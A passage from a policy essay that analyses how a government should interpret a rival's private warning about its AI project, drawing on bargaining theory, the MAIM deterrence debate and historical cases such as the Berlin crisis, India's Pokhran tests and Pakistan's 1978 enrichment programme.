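A recipient that believes a warning about AI might move its chips, tighten security at the lab and arrest people it suspects of spying. Suppose a bluffer would gain G if the recipient stopped the project and lose H if the recipient defended it instead. If q is the probability that the recipient stops, bluffing is worthwhile only when qG > (1 − q)H, or q > H ÷ (G + H). With G at 40 and H at 20, the bluffer needs more than a one-in-three chance of success. If the recipient could easily move the lab to a hidden, hardened site, H might be 80, and the bluffer would need more than a two-in-three chance. A warning is therefore better evidence of resolve when the recipient has good ways to respond, provided that the sender knows this and that those responses don't also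 deter resolved senders from giving warnings.

Schelling described another way to show resolve, which is to take a risk that both sides share. If two climbers are roped together and one moves towards the edge of a cliff, both might fall, so moving shows how much the dispute matters to that climber. A private threat can create a similar risk because it prolongs a crisis in which something may go wrong. After a warning about its AI project, for example, a rival could mistake an ordinary power failure at its lab for sabotage.

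The size of the sender's demand may also reveal its resolve. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) analyses a bargaining model in which larger demands make a state look more willing to fight, as long as both sides share in the benefits of avoiding conflict. This is probably because a state reluctant to fight would rather make a modest demand that is likely to be met. By this logic, a demand to shut down a training programme is better evidence of resolve than a request to delay it by a month. Trager also finds that states will offer compromises even though doing so suggests they would settle for still less. If the envoy first demands a halt and then asks only for a slowdown, the adviser will probably wonder how much less the sender would accept.

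### Covert acts as signals

A sender can also act in secret and let only the recipient notice. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that rivals can both understand and believe such signals. They study covert Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

They give three reasons why a covert operation can show resolve. The state spends resources it cannot recover, it risks the other side escalating the conflict, and its leader takes a political risk at home because opponents of the policy may find out. A cautious government would avoid all three by doing nothing.

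O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the argument persuasive but notes that the same facts could suggest weakness. Covert action usually costs less than open intervention and is less likely to cause escalation, and a leader who insists on secrecy may be planning to back down if the operation is exposed. By O'Rourke's count, the United States attempted regime change covertly 66 times during the Cold War and overtly only six times. In most of these cases, American leaders rejected an invasion because the stakes were too low.

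Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that observers consider what else the state could have done. If open force was never practical, they compare the covert operation with inaction or diplomacy, and it looks bold. This helps a sender that wants to threaten a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, because the recipient knows how dangerous an open attack would be for both of them. But O'Rourke also asks whether a covert operation can show that a state is ready to do anything other than act covertly. If a few of the lab's chips failed on the day of the envoy's visit, the recipient would have good reason to expect more tampering but much less reason to expect missiles. It might also not realise that the failures were a message.

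### Evidence from the Berlin crisis

Katagiri and Min tested how much private words influence a government during a crisis. From 1958 to 1963 the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. The researchers collected over 18,000 documents, nearly all of them once secret or gathered by American intelligence, and divided them into three groups:

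- 3,977 State Department documents recorded what Soviet officials said in private.
- 10,715 translations by a CIA monitoring service recorded what the Soviet Union said in public.
- 3,726 White House documents recorded what American leaders and their advisers thought.

They split the texts into segments of about 300 words and read 1,909 themselves. In the Soviet statements they looked for expressions of willingness to use force over Berlin, whether explicit threats of war or hints about closing the access routes. In the White House papers they looked for signs that Americans perceived such willingness. They then trained a statistical model on their judgments to classify the rest. For material actions they searched *New York Times* reports and found 91 hostile events. In most of these the other side stopped or detained military convoys, but the list also includes the building of the Berlin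 Wall.

Katagiri and Min measured American belief by counting the White House documents each week that expressed a perception of Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5. The table shows estimates of how much one additional signal raised that number, taken from the version of the paper they circulated in April 2018, before publication. It counts only statements by high-ranking officials, and the ranges cover estimates with and without controls for factors such as American elections.

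| One additional signal | Immediate rise | Long-run rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private statement | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Private statements thus had roughly half the effect of actions. Public statements had the least effect, although audience-cost theory predicts they would have the most. Min attributes the result to the volume of information officials have to deal with. Governments say a great deal in public, to several audiences at once, and a foreign official can't tell which remarks to take seriously. A private message is rarer and has one intended reader. Soviet private statements also varied less than public ones in how threatening they were.

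Katagiri and Min illustrate the problem with the Middle East war of October 1973, when the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. The Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Public statements about AI are at least as hard to interpret, because company executives and politicians make alarming ones for many reasons, but a private demand about one named project would stand out from them.

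The comparison between private and public statements is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate for public statements by high-ranking officials is so imprecise that its 95% range includes an effect as large as the estimate for private statements. The contrast is clearer across statements from all Soviet sources. The figures are also effects per statement, and the Soviet Union made far more public statements than private ones, so the public statements' combined influence could have been considerable.

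The measure of belief has problems too. One of the White House documents that Katagiri and Min quote as an example largely relays what Khrushchev had said in a private conversation. A week with many such reports would look like a week of rising concern, even if the officials who read them thought he was bluffing. They also assume that when Soviet threats and American concern rose together, the threats helped to cause the concern.

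Even if the White House believed the threats, it did not give in to Khrushchev's demands. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, but by the following May he had withdrawn the ultimatum. The study covers only one crisis and one recipient. The Americans also knew a great deal about the Soviet forces, so Khrushchev's private words drew attention to a danger that was already plain. An envoy who hints at disabling a training run has no similarly visible force to point to.

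*Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023), a thesis on the Cuban Missile Crisis, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that private signals were sometimes meaningful and seldom differed much from public ones.

### Would a state attack an AI project?

A recipient can accept all of this about private diplomacy and still think the threat is empty, because it doubts that any state would attack an AI project. Many analysts share that doubt.

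The recipient may think the warning is a bluff partly because there is no clear red line. This allows what David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, calls "salami slicing". The recipient can enlarge a training run slightly, or hand one more research task to its models, without taking any step that seems to justify an attack. After ten such steps without consequences, it may conclude that the sender will tolerate an eleventh.

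The damage may also be temporary. Abecassis notes that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they detect tampering. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis had seen by April 2025, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not seen one in which hacking or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

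Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI programme loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. In the simplified game above, the recipient lost 100 if attacked and 40 if it stopped. If it also lost only 40 in an attack, it would refuse whenever it saw any chance of a bluff. So a recipient can believe the threat and still ignore it. To change the recipient's mind, the sender would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which would be harder to believe because it would be more dangerous for the sender.

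Fear of retaliation is probably the best reason to suspect a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, since the United States might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Missiles would be worse because, as Delaney points out, China seems unable to fire its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear. An American official would therefore have good grounds to doubt a Chinese envoy who hinted at a missile strike, and a Chinese official could doubt an American threat for similar reasons.

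Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these doubts. On capability, they argue that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most labs as lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A lab could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

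They argue that states would be willing to carry out sabotage, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it, and need little excuse to do so. Attacking a civilian data centre may seem unthinkable now, but mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself.

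They also argue that sabotage can be useful without ending a project. If the sender ties its threats to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a determined rival may choose safer ones. If the rival continues anyway, it has to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it concedes a good deal to a rival that has been told to stop, which could accept some sabotage and carry on.

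The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if the adviser considers each kind of threat separately. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, while no nuclear power has bombed another's data centres. One commenter on Delaney's essay thought that if China feared American AI, it would be about 95% likely to use the milder forms of sabotage and about 20% likely to launch direct strikes. These are one person's guesses, but the gap between them is plausible. "Steps of our own" could easily be a sincere threat of hacking and a bluff about anything more violent.

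A warning makes secret sabotage riskier for the sender, because the recipient has an obvious suspect for any malfunction that follows a demand to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that would never learn who was responsible. But a sender that plans secret sabotage still gives up some of its deniability by warning. It might do so because it seriously wants the recipient to stop, or because it has no sabotage planned.

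### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the dispute for the case in which China threatens an American project. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone reaches superintelligence: 70%.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months: 60%.
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

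Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a one-in-four chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold.

The first two numbers matter most to an American adviser interpreting a Chinese warning. Together they imply a 42% chance that China will both fear American superintelligence and attack effectively. If the adviser takes the warning as proof that the fear is real, the chance rises to the second number, 60%. The chance of some attack should be higher still, because Delaney's figure excludes an attack that caused a delay of three months, even though such an attack would show that Beijing hadn't been bluffing.

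Delaney gives reasons to doubt each number. The second is no higher than 60% partly because a state may struggle to begin such attacks even when the strategic logic favours them. On the third, Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff. This fits Sartori's argument, since a reputation for bluffing makes the sender less credible. It is hard to know whether a reputation earned through public statements would carry over to a private message.

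The readers who commented on the essay disagreed in both directions. The one who expected mild sabotage multiplied 90%, 95% and 70% to get about 60%, but put the chance of the extreme version at only about 17%. Another thought 70% was far too high for the first premise. This reader expected China's senior leaders to find the idea of disempowerment by AI outlandish, and their own technology executives to keep assuring them that China was close behind. Because readers disagreed so much about the inputs, Delaney's 25% estimate is most useful for listing what an adviser would have to believe, and it gives little support to anyone who is confident that a warning is empty.

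### What would change the recipient's mind

A recipient should stop treating the warning as a bluff when the sender does something a bluffer probably wouldn't do. If the recipient initially thinks the sender is equally likely to be resolved or bluffing, and a resolved sender is five times more likely than a bluffer to take the step, its estimate that the sender is resolved rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Showing evidence from inside the lab can have this effect if the sender loses a valuable source by doing so.

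The sender could create an audience without going public. If it told several allied governments about its demand and deadline, letting the deadline pass would damage its reputation with them, and the recipient's own citizens would still know nothing. The recipient would have to learn that the allies knew, and each additional government would make a leak more likely.

The sender could also pause a comparable training run of its own until the deadline. A government that only wanted to hold back a competitor would be reluctant to do this, so the pause would make the sender's stated fear of the technology more believable. But it would not show that the sender was willing to attack, because a state can be afraid of a project and still be more afraid of the war that might follow from sabotaging it.

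The sender of a warning can most easily show that it is willing to attack by carrying out a small version of the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating gradually for this reason, and Delaney agrees that doing so could convince Washington that Beijing was serious. The Berlin study also found that actions influenced the White House more than words did. If an envoy said that the lab's cooling system would fail for ten minutes on Thursday, and it did, few of the recipient's officials would still call the warning a bluff, and they would argue instead about whether the sender planned to go further.

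## The warning as a disclosure of spying

Even if the adviser decides that the envoy is bluffing about an attack, the envoy still knew the name of the training programme, and the recipient's security service will want to find out how.

### What the message gives away

Any warning about a particular project shows that the sender knows the project exists. The sender knows at least the details in the warning and may know more, because a careful envoy will leave things out. How the sender learned them is harder to work out, since the same fact can reach a foreign government in several ways.

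| Likely source | What the envoy might mention | How the recipient might react |
|---|---|---|
| Public clues | A power contract, a job advert or a figure that the lab published | Publish less |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment or power lines | Cover the equipment or move it |
| Intercepted messages | The wording of an email or the date of a call | Change how staff communicate |
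| A human source | An unreleased result or an argument in a meeting | Question everyone who knew |

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe similar reactions to all kinds of secret intelligence. A government can move or cover whatever appears in a photograph, and it can change its communication channels once it learns that a rival is listening. A human source may face expulsion, prison or death.

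The recipient can easily misidentify how the sender got its information. A hacker who reads a researcher's laptop learns much the same things as a spy at the next desk, and someone may have accidentally mentioned an internal name in a conference talk.

Each added detail makes the warning more believable and narrows the search for its source, but at different rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recipient starts with a 0.5 probability that the sender has access to the lab rather than guessing. The envoy says that the lab is preparing a large training run. Anyone who follows the industry could say that, so the estimate stays at 0.5. Then the envoy gives the run's internal name. If a sender with access would get it right nine times in ten and a guesser one time in twenty, the estimate rises to about 0.95. The envoy then gives the correct start date. If a sender with access would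 get that right nine times in ten and a guesser one time in ten, the estimate rises above 0.99.

Perhaps 2,000 people know about the run, 300 know its name, and 40 know both its name and its date. By adding the date, the envoy raised the recipient's estimate by about five percentage points and cleared 260 of the 300 suspects. A sender that wants to protect its source should stop at the first detail that someone would be unlikely to guess.

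None of this shows that the sender is willing to attack, unless it has given up a source that it could have kept.

### Pokhran in December 1995

The United States gave India a private warning with evidence attached in 1995, and part of the American record is now public. India had tested one nuclear device, in 1974, at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. According to an extract from Vinay Sitapati's biography of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao on the news site Scroll.in, Rao ordered preparations in late November 1995 for new tests, scheduled for 19 December.

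American satellites photographed the preparations, but the analysts had trouble interpreting the pictures. Some of their emails are among the declassified papers that Burr (2013) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The analysts were watching cables that could carry measurements out of a test shaft. The cables seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, possibly because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle. The pictures also showed trucks, a crowd of workers and what looked like a satellite dish.

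On 10 December the State Department nevertheless ordered an urgent approach to the Indian government to express "grave concerns". It avoided public statements because it thought they would be counterproductive, and told an American official visiting Tokyo to ask Japan to object too. Frank Wisner, the US ambassador, then met Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that Wisner produced the imagery after the Indians asked why Washington expected a test. The imagery showed vehicles and test equipment being moved.

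According to Sitapati, Varma asked to keep the photographs so that he could show them to the scientists. Wisner hugged them and said, "These are part of my body." He had good reason to refuse, because the scientists could have used the photographs to study how much detail the satellite captured, and might have worked out from the shadows what time of day it passed over.

The warning did not stay private. On 15 December, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence suspected India of preparing a test. Some Indian journalists and politicians were convinced that Washington had planted the story, although Burr writes that the reporter was following up a lead from an expert outside government. Like the two governments in Jervis's Samoa example, they mistook an independent act for official policy. In fact, the State Department had feared that a leak would make it very difficult for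 Rao to back down, according to Fair (2005) in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*. Indian newspapers did urge him to defy the Americans.

Wisner's private warning probably came before the newspaper story. State Department talking points dated 15 December already discuss the situation after his approach, although Sitapati places the meeting a few days after the story.

On 19 December India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, denied that India was going to test a bomb. By Sitapati's account, Bill Clinton telephoned Rao around two days later and asked about what American cameras had picked up. Rao called it routine maintenance and then added, "There is right now no plan to explode. But yes, we are ready." He later ordered the scientists to take the bomb out of its shaft.

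### Why Rao did not test

The simplest explanation is that the warning worked. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for the US Congress, says that many observers credit the American protests with persuading India to call off the explosions. Sitapati objects that Rao considered testing again only a few months later, when American pressure and the threat of sanctions would have been much the same.

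This objection is weaker than it looks, because Sitapati also reports that India had no hydrogen bomb ready in December 1995 but had one by about March 1996. If so, Rao had more to gain from testing in the spring, and a threat strong enough to stop him in December might not have stopped him then.

Rao may also never have decided to test, and on 15 December American officials didn't believe he had. A State Department intelligence report the following month called it "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising a test. According to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the Americans thought he feared crippling sanctions, saw his chances in the coming election improving, and wanted to be remembered for his economic reforms. Sitapati replies that Rao let the countdown run until at least seven days before the planned test, which is unlikely if he never intended to test.

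The journalist Shekhar Gupta suspects that Rao staged the preparations, ordering visible digging so that the Americans would catch him. That would have advertised India's capability and bought the scientists time to finish the hydrogen bomb. Gupta argues in ThePrint that the preparations never got far enough for satellites to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with the analysts' emails about cables and trucks, and the theory rests on speculation about a famously secretive man.

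The warning most likely helped Rao, a cautious prime minister, postpone a decision he hadn't fully made. Wisner's photograph mattered because it stopped India from denying that anything was happening at the site, but Rao also had his own reasons to avoid sanctions.

### Why the tests of 1998 were a surprise

Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist BJP was prime minister for less than two weeks in May 1996. He approved a nuclear test, then withdrew his approval because his government was about to fall. The Americans noticed more activity at Pokhran that spring, but Fair reports that they missed at least one nuclear explosive scientists had placed in a shaft. Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998. India exploded several devices on 11 and 13 May, and Washington learned of the first tests only after they happened.

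Clark argues that India learned from the 1995 warning what American analysts looked for. The Indian teams now worked at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking spots by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and hid the cables under sand and local plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, and at the site they wore army fatigues to look like maintenance crews from above.

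They guarded against other kinds of spying too. They used code words for the shafts on the radio, including "White House". Even senior cabinet ministers didn't know of the decision. India also prepared for a routine missile test at Chandipur as if it were a more important one. Chandipur is on the east coast, more than a thousand miles from Pokhran, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on it.

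Rao already knew in 1995 that satellites passed over Pokhran. The photograph and the conversation about it were more useful because they gave him an idea of which signs had exposed India. Clark is confident that this made the later deception possible. Best says only that the protest "may" have given the Indians insight into American methods, and this caution is probably right, because several other things went wrong in Washington.

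Slow analysis may have been the most important reason the United States missed India's preparations. Burr writes that satellite images could have provided early warning but that nobody analysed them in time. The Independent reported that clear evidence reached Washington around midnight before the tests, when the analysts responsible were not on alert. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral whom the CIA director asked to investigate, concluded that the agencies collected far more pictures than they could read. He told reporters there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". If these accounts are right, India's concealment delayed the discovery but did not prevent it, and a better-staffed office might have caught the preparations.

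American coverage was also thin. According to Best, the monitoring of Pokhran was regular but not constant. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) reported that the CIA had failed to recruit any spies who knew India's nuclear intentions. The Americans therefore depended heavily on the one kind of evidence Wisner had shown Varma.

Many officials also did not expect a test, even though the BJP had campaigned on a promise to "induct" nuclear weapons. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Karl Inderfurth, the State Department's senior official for South Asia at the time of the tests, called the surprise a policy failure as well as an intelligence failure. Fair's interviews suggest that American officials trusted sanctions and warmer relations to restrain India. They underestimated India's fear that a treaty banning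 nuclear tests would soon make the consequences of testing much worse. Indian diplomats reinforced the mistake by promising no surprise tests.

Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that India's retreat after the 1995 warning helped convince analysts that it would hold back again, which may have contributed to their failure to foresee the 1998 tests. A sender whose warning seems to have worked should therefore be wary, because the recipient now knows more about how the sender watches it and the sender's own analysts may look less carefully.

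### The disclosure dilemma

Wisner faced what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma. A state that reveals secret evidence of another's misconduct can gain what they call incrimination benefits, because others are then more likely to act. It can also incur adaptation costs, because rivals can change their behaviour in harmful ways, such as hiding what the state used to watch. The dilemma exists only when both the benefits and the costs are substantial.

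During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles and won a great deal of support. In March 1963, the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment that found the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

A state might try to avoid the problem by announcing its conclusion and leaving out the evidence. Carnegie and Carson call this scrubbing and think it usually fails, because the audience can't check the claim and knows the state has an interest in the outcome. They quote Simon Chesterman, who thinks it reasonable for a recipient in that position "to suspect that they are being manipulated". An envoy who says only "we know what you are doing" should expect the same suspicion.

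*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes a trusted international organisation as the solution, and argues that it can examine nuclear intelligence and act on it without exposing how a state collected it. This works well when a state needs to convince other governments, but a private warning has to convince the target, who has the most to gain from learning about the source. An inspectorate could still help if the sender gave it the evidence and the inspectors then asked for a visit without saying why, but the target would have to agree to inspections first.

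Some disclosures do little harm to future spying, because the target may already know that a satellite is overhead or may lack the money to move its facility. Showing a photograph of a very large data centre also does little harm, since the lab can hardly hide the building.

### Pakistan in 1978

With Pakistan, by contrast, the United States at first withheld its evidence. By late 1978 it knew that Pakistan was secretly buying parts for a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. Carnegie and Carson use this as an example of a state keeping its evidence secret even though publicity would have helped it organise pressure. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that one reason was the CIA's worry, that November, that a formal protest would help the Pakistanis learn how much American intelligence knew, and so compromise its sources.

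That month, however, Washington warned 12 governments whose companies could supply nuclear technology. The warning included what Washington called "highly sensitive information" that Pakistan was working on the design of a nuclear explosive. A second collection, National Security Archive (2011), also includes an instruction to American diplomats not to share their concerns with India. So Washington told the countries that could block sales and avoided telling Pakistan or its main enemy, India. A state worried about a rival's AI project could similarly warn the suppliers of chips or chipmaking equipment before it warns the rival.

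The silence towards Pakistan lasted only a couple of months. The US ambassador, Arthur Hummel, later recalled showing satellite photographs of the centrifuge plant at Kahuta to General Zia, Pakistan's ruler, in January 1979. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to visit anywhere they liked. When Hummel tried to accept, foreign ministry officials refused, saying that India didn't allow inspections either. By March, Hummel told British and French diplomats, neither Zia nor his foreign minister was denying the effort to build a bomb, but both refused to stop it. Washington suspended aid in April, but the programme continued.

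India and Pakistan both saw photographs, but only India held back. Pakistani officials regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival, whereas Rao had an economic programme to protect and could test later. The comparison is rough, because Washington had other reasons to be lenient with Pakistan, including fear that the country would become unstable. But it suggests that proof of spying can settle a dispute about the facts without changing what the recipient wants. A government that believes its future depends on an AI project might respond to perfect evidence as Zia did.

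### A sender that pretends to know

An envoy can also claim to know more than the sender does. Suppose a government suspects, from public clues alone, that a rival lab will soon start a secret training run. Its envoy says, "We know what you have planned for March," and the government watches what the recipient does. The warning cannot expose a source, because the government has none.

Almost any reaction can help the sender. An official who denies a March run might add that nothing will start before June. The lab might pause, and its power use would fall. Or the security service might question a particular team, which would show the sender where the important work is done.

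Suppose the sender thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the run exists. If it does, the recipient lab has a 0.5 chance of visibly cutting its activity in the week after the warning. If it doesn't, the chance of a similar drop is only 0.05. If the lab then cuts its activity as a precaution, the sender's estimate rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.03), or about 0.87.

Even in the Indian case, the photograph could make Washington look better informed than it was. Wisner presented the evidence firmly while analysts were still puzzling over the cables and officials doubted that Rao had decided whether to test. Rao then told Clinton that India was ready and had the capability. Fair reports that Washington also took Mukherjee's denial as a sign of a genuine decision not to test, because India would lose credibility if satellites caught it continuing its preparations. By the same logic, a denial that the sender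 of the warning can easily check is stronger evidence than an angry one. Zia's invitation to inspectors sounded impressive at first, but became less convincing when Hummel tried to accept it.

A recipient that reads a warning as proof of spying may also spend months suspecting loyal staff, and its search for an informant might turn up intrusions that have nothing to do with the warning. Years after 1995, Jaswant Singh, a former Indian foreign minister, suggested that a mole had told the Americans about the preparations. Strobe Talbott, a former US deputy secretary of state, dismissed the idea. "We had photographs," he told reporters in Delhi, according to Rediff. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a mole, because a government with a mole to protect would also credit its satellites, and a mole could have told it where to point them.

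A sender could even encourage this. If the sender's hackers had found a fact that only 12 people knew, an envoy who mentioned it might set the lab's best researchers against one another while the hackers carried on.

The recipient's best defence is to react the same way whether or not the claim is true. It can refuse to comment on any project, keep the lab's workload steady for a few weeks and search for a leak during the security checks it already runs. But then a recipient with nothing to hide can't say so, and refusing to comment won't calm a sender that is sincerely afraid.

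### What outsiders can see of an AI project

An outsider can see the size of an AI project much more easily than its purpose. Power lines, substations, cooling equipment and construction show up in satellite images and often in planning documents. Chip orders leave traces with suppliers and shippers. But a new training method isn't visible from outside, and an unreleased model may exist only on the lab's servers. To learn about those, the sender of the warning needs a person inside the lab, access to its network or a talkative employee.

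Labs publish some of this information themselves. A Chinese envoy could quote Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and the Americans would have no reason to look for a spy.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that too much of what matters in an AI project is hidden for deterrence to work. He says that MAIM relies on states observing computing power, chips and data centres, although progress may come from better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than leading American models, needed much less infrastructure, and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

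A state could therefore see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that a dash for superintelligence has begun, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. It could also miss a new architecture altogether and do nothing. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can report it, and that a dozen or more American labs, some with several sites, are a lot to watch. More spying also creates trouble, because a spy checking whether a lab has crossed a line can steal its methods at the same time.

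Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for reducing them. They point out that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice. They also hope that states will agree to measures such as checking where chips are and using AI systems to help inspect data centres. Arnold had already objected to relying on future AI tools that might arrive only after the dangerous threshold has passed.

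The reply is a fair defence of MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it is less reassuring to the recipient of a warning, who has to decide whether the sender has understood this particular project. Cables running into a shaft at a nuclear test site have few innocent uses, yet American analysts couldn't say for certain what they were seeing. A data centre has many innocent uses, so if the envoy's only evidence is a satellite picture, the recipient can reasonably suspect that the sender has misjudged what is inside.

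The recipient's suspicions will also depend on which country it is. Arnold thinks American labs are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, where the state can watch staff more freely. If he is right, an American adviser who hears an accurate internal detail from a Chinese envoy should first suspect a breach at the lab. Many leading Chinese firms release their models openly, so a Chinese adviser who hears such a detail from an American envoy has better reason to check whether the company published it.

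A demand can expose the sender's source even if the envoy shows no evidence. The lab could obey a precise demand such as "Do not start the run you have planned for March," but the sender could hardly make it without inside knowledge or a lucky guess. "Do not connect the second building to the grid" reveals almost nothing about the sender's sources, and a satellite might later show whether the lab had complied. But the second building might be meant for serving customers, and the dangerous run might already be under way in the first.

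## The warning as a prelude to attack

At worst, the rival could conclude that the sender has decided, or nearly decided, to attack, and that the envoy's visit is one of the last steps before it does. The rival could suspect this because a state that can see inside its lab may also have been choosing targets there.

A government in that position could still want to send an envoy. It may want a record so that it can later tell its allies and its own public that it gave the rival a chance. It may want to see how the recipient and other states react before it commits itself. Or it may be offering the rival a last way out, hoping to avoid an attack. The recipient's answer could prevent a war if the sender is offering a way out, but not if the sender only wants a record.

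### Threat, ultimatum or pretext

In a conditional threat, the sender says it will attack if the recipient refuses a demand, and it may leave the timing open. An ultimatum adds a deadline and a stated penalty. A pretext can use the same words as either, but the sender plans to attack whatever the recipient answers.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, surrender Osama bin Laden and the rest of al-Qaeda or "share in their fate". *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on how states coerce each other over nuclear programmes, cites this demand as an example of an insincere threat. Bush later explained that exposing the Taliban's defiance would "firm up our justification for a military strike".

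That ultimatum was public, and a private one makes a poor pretext for an attack because it justifies nothing until somebody publishes it. A sender that wanted a record would probably put its demand in writing or tell other governments about it. If its envoy speaks to the adviser alone and leaves nothing in writing, the sender is less likely to be building a case for attack, although it could release its own account afterwards.

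The demand itself gives better clues. The adviser should be suspicious if no lab could comply by the deadline, if the envoy can't say what would count as compliance, or if the demand grows after each concession. In 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut off exports to make Japan change its policy in Asia. Japan offered significant concessions on 28 August. Roosevelt replied with two more conditions on 3 September, and with another ten on 26 November, when the Japanese ambassador was ready to comply. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would last whatever they did, and they went to war. But Roosevelt may not have been looking for a pretext. A greedy or divided sender can also keep adding demands, and a recipient could easily mistake it for one that has already chosen war.

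### Would an attacker give notice?

The main argument against reading the warning as a prelude to attack is that an attacker who gives warning loses the advantage of surprise. How much that loss matters depends on what the attacker plans to do.

A warning would hinder covert tampering more than other kinds of attack. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are partly random and their results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a saboteur who corrupts the data or the model weights can hope that engineers will blame bad luck. A warned lab would be much less inclined to blame bad luck. It could repeat part of the training on separate machines, compare the results with earlier saved versions and check who had access to the data.

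A missile attack on a data centre needs less secrecy, because the building can't move and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. After a warning, the lab could send its staff home and copy its model weights to another site, but the chips would still be there. So a warning would seriously hinder an attacker that wants to destroy a particular model, but would matter fairly little to one that wants to destroy the capacity to train the next.

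A state about to attack a rival's data centre might even want the engineers to leave first, since their deaths would make retaliation more likely. Iran's attack on an American air base in Qatar in June 2025 is a similar case. Iran fired 14 missiles in reply to American bombing, and President Trump said that it had given enough notice for the United States to evacuate the base. Air defences intercepted 13 missiles and let the last one land on empty ground. The United States Institute of Peace describes the attack as apparently choreographed to allow both sides to calm down.

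Israel gave Syria no such notice in 2007. That year Israeli intelligence found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert. George W. Bush recalls in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked him to bomb it. Bush preferred to reveal the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with the threat of force in reserve. Olmert rejected this plan, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate.

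This case supports the argument from surprise. Israel wanted to destroy one building, could do it in one night, and had to act before the reactor started up, after which a strike could spread radioactive material. A warning would have given Syria time to strengthen its defences or start the reactor. But Bush had much the same evidence and wanted to warn first, so a state's choice also depends on how much it trusts diplomacy. Israel's silence also let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, save face by pretending that little had happened, a benefit that scholars usually credit to private warnings.

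### Why compliance has to bring safety

Even if the adviser believes that the sender is ready to attack, complying makes sense only if it would make an attack less likely. Thomas Schelling's example was the threat "One more step and I shoot", which works only if the target also believes that the gunman won't shoot if the target stops.

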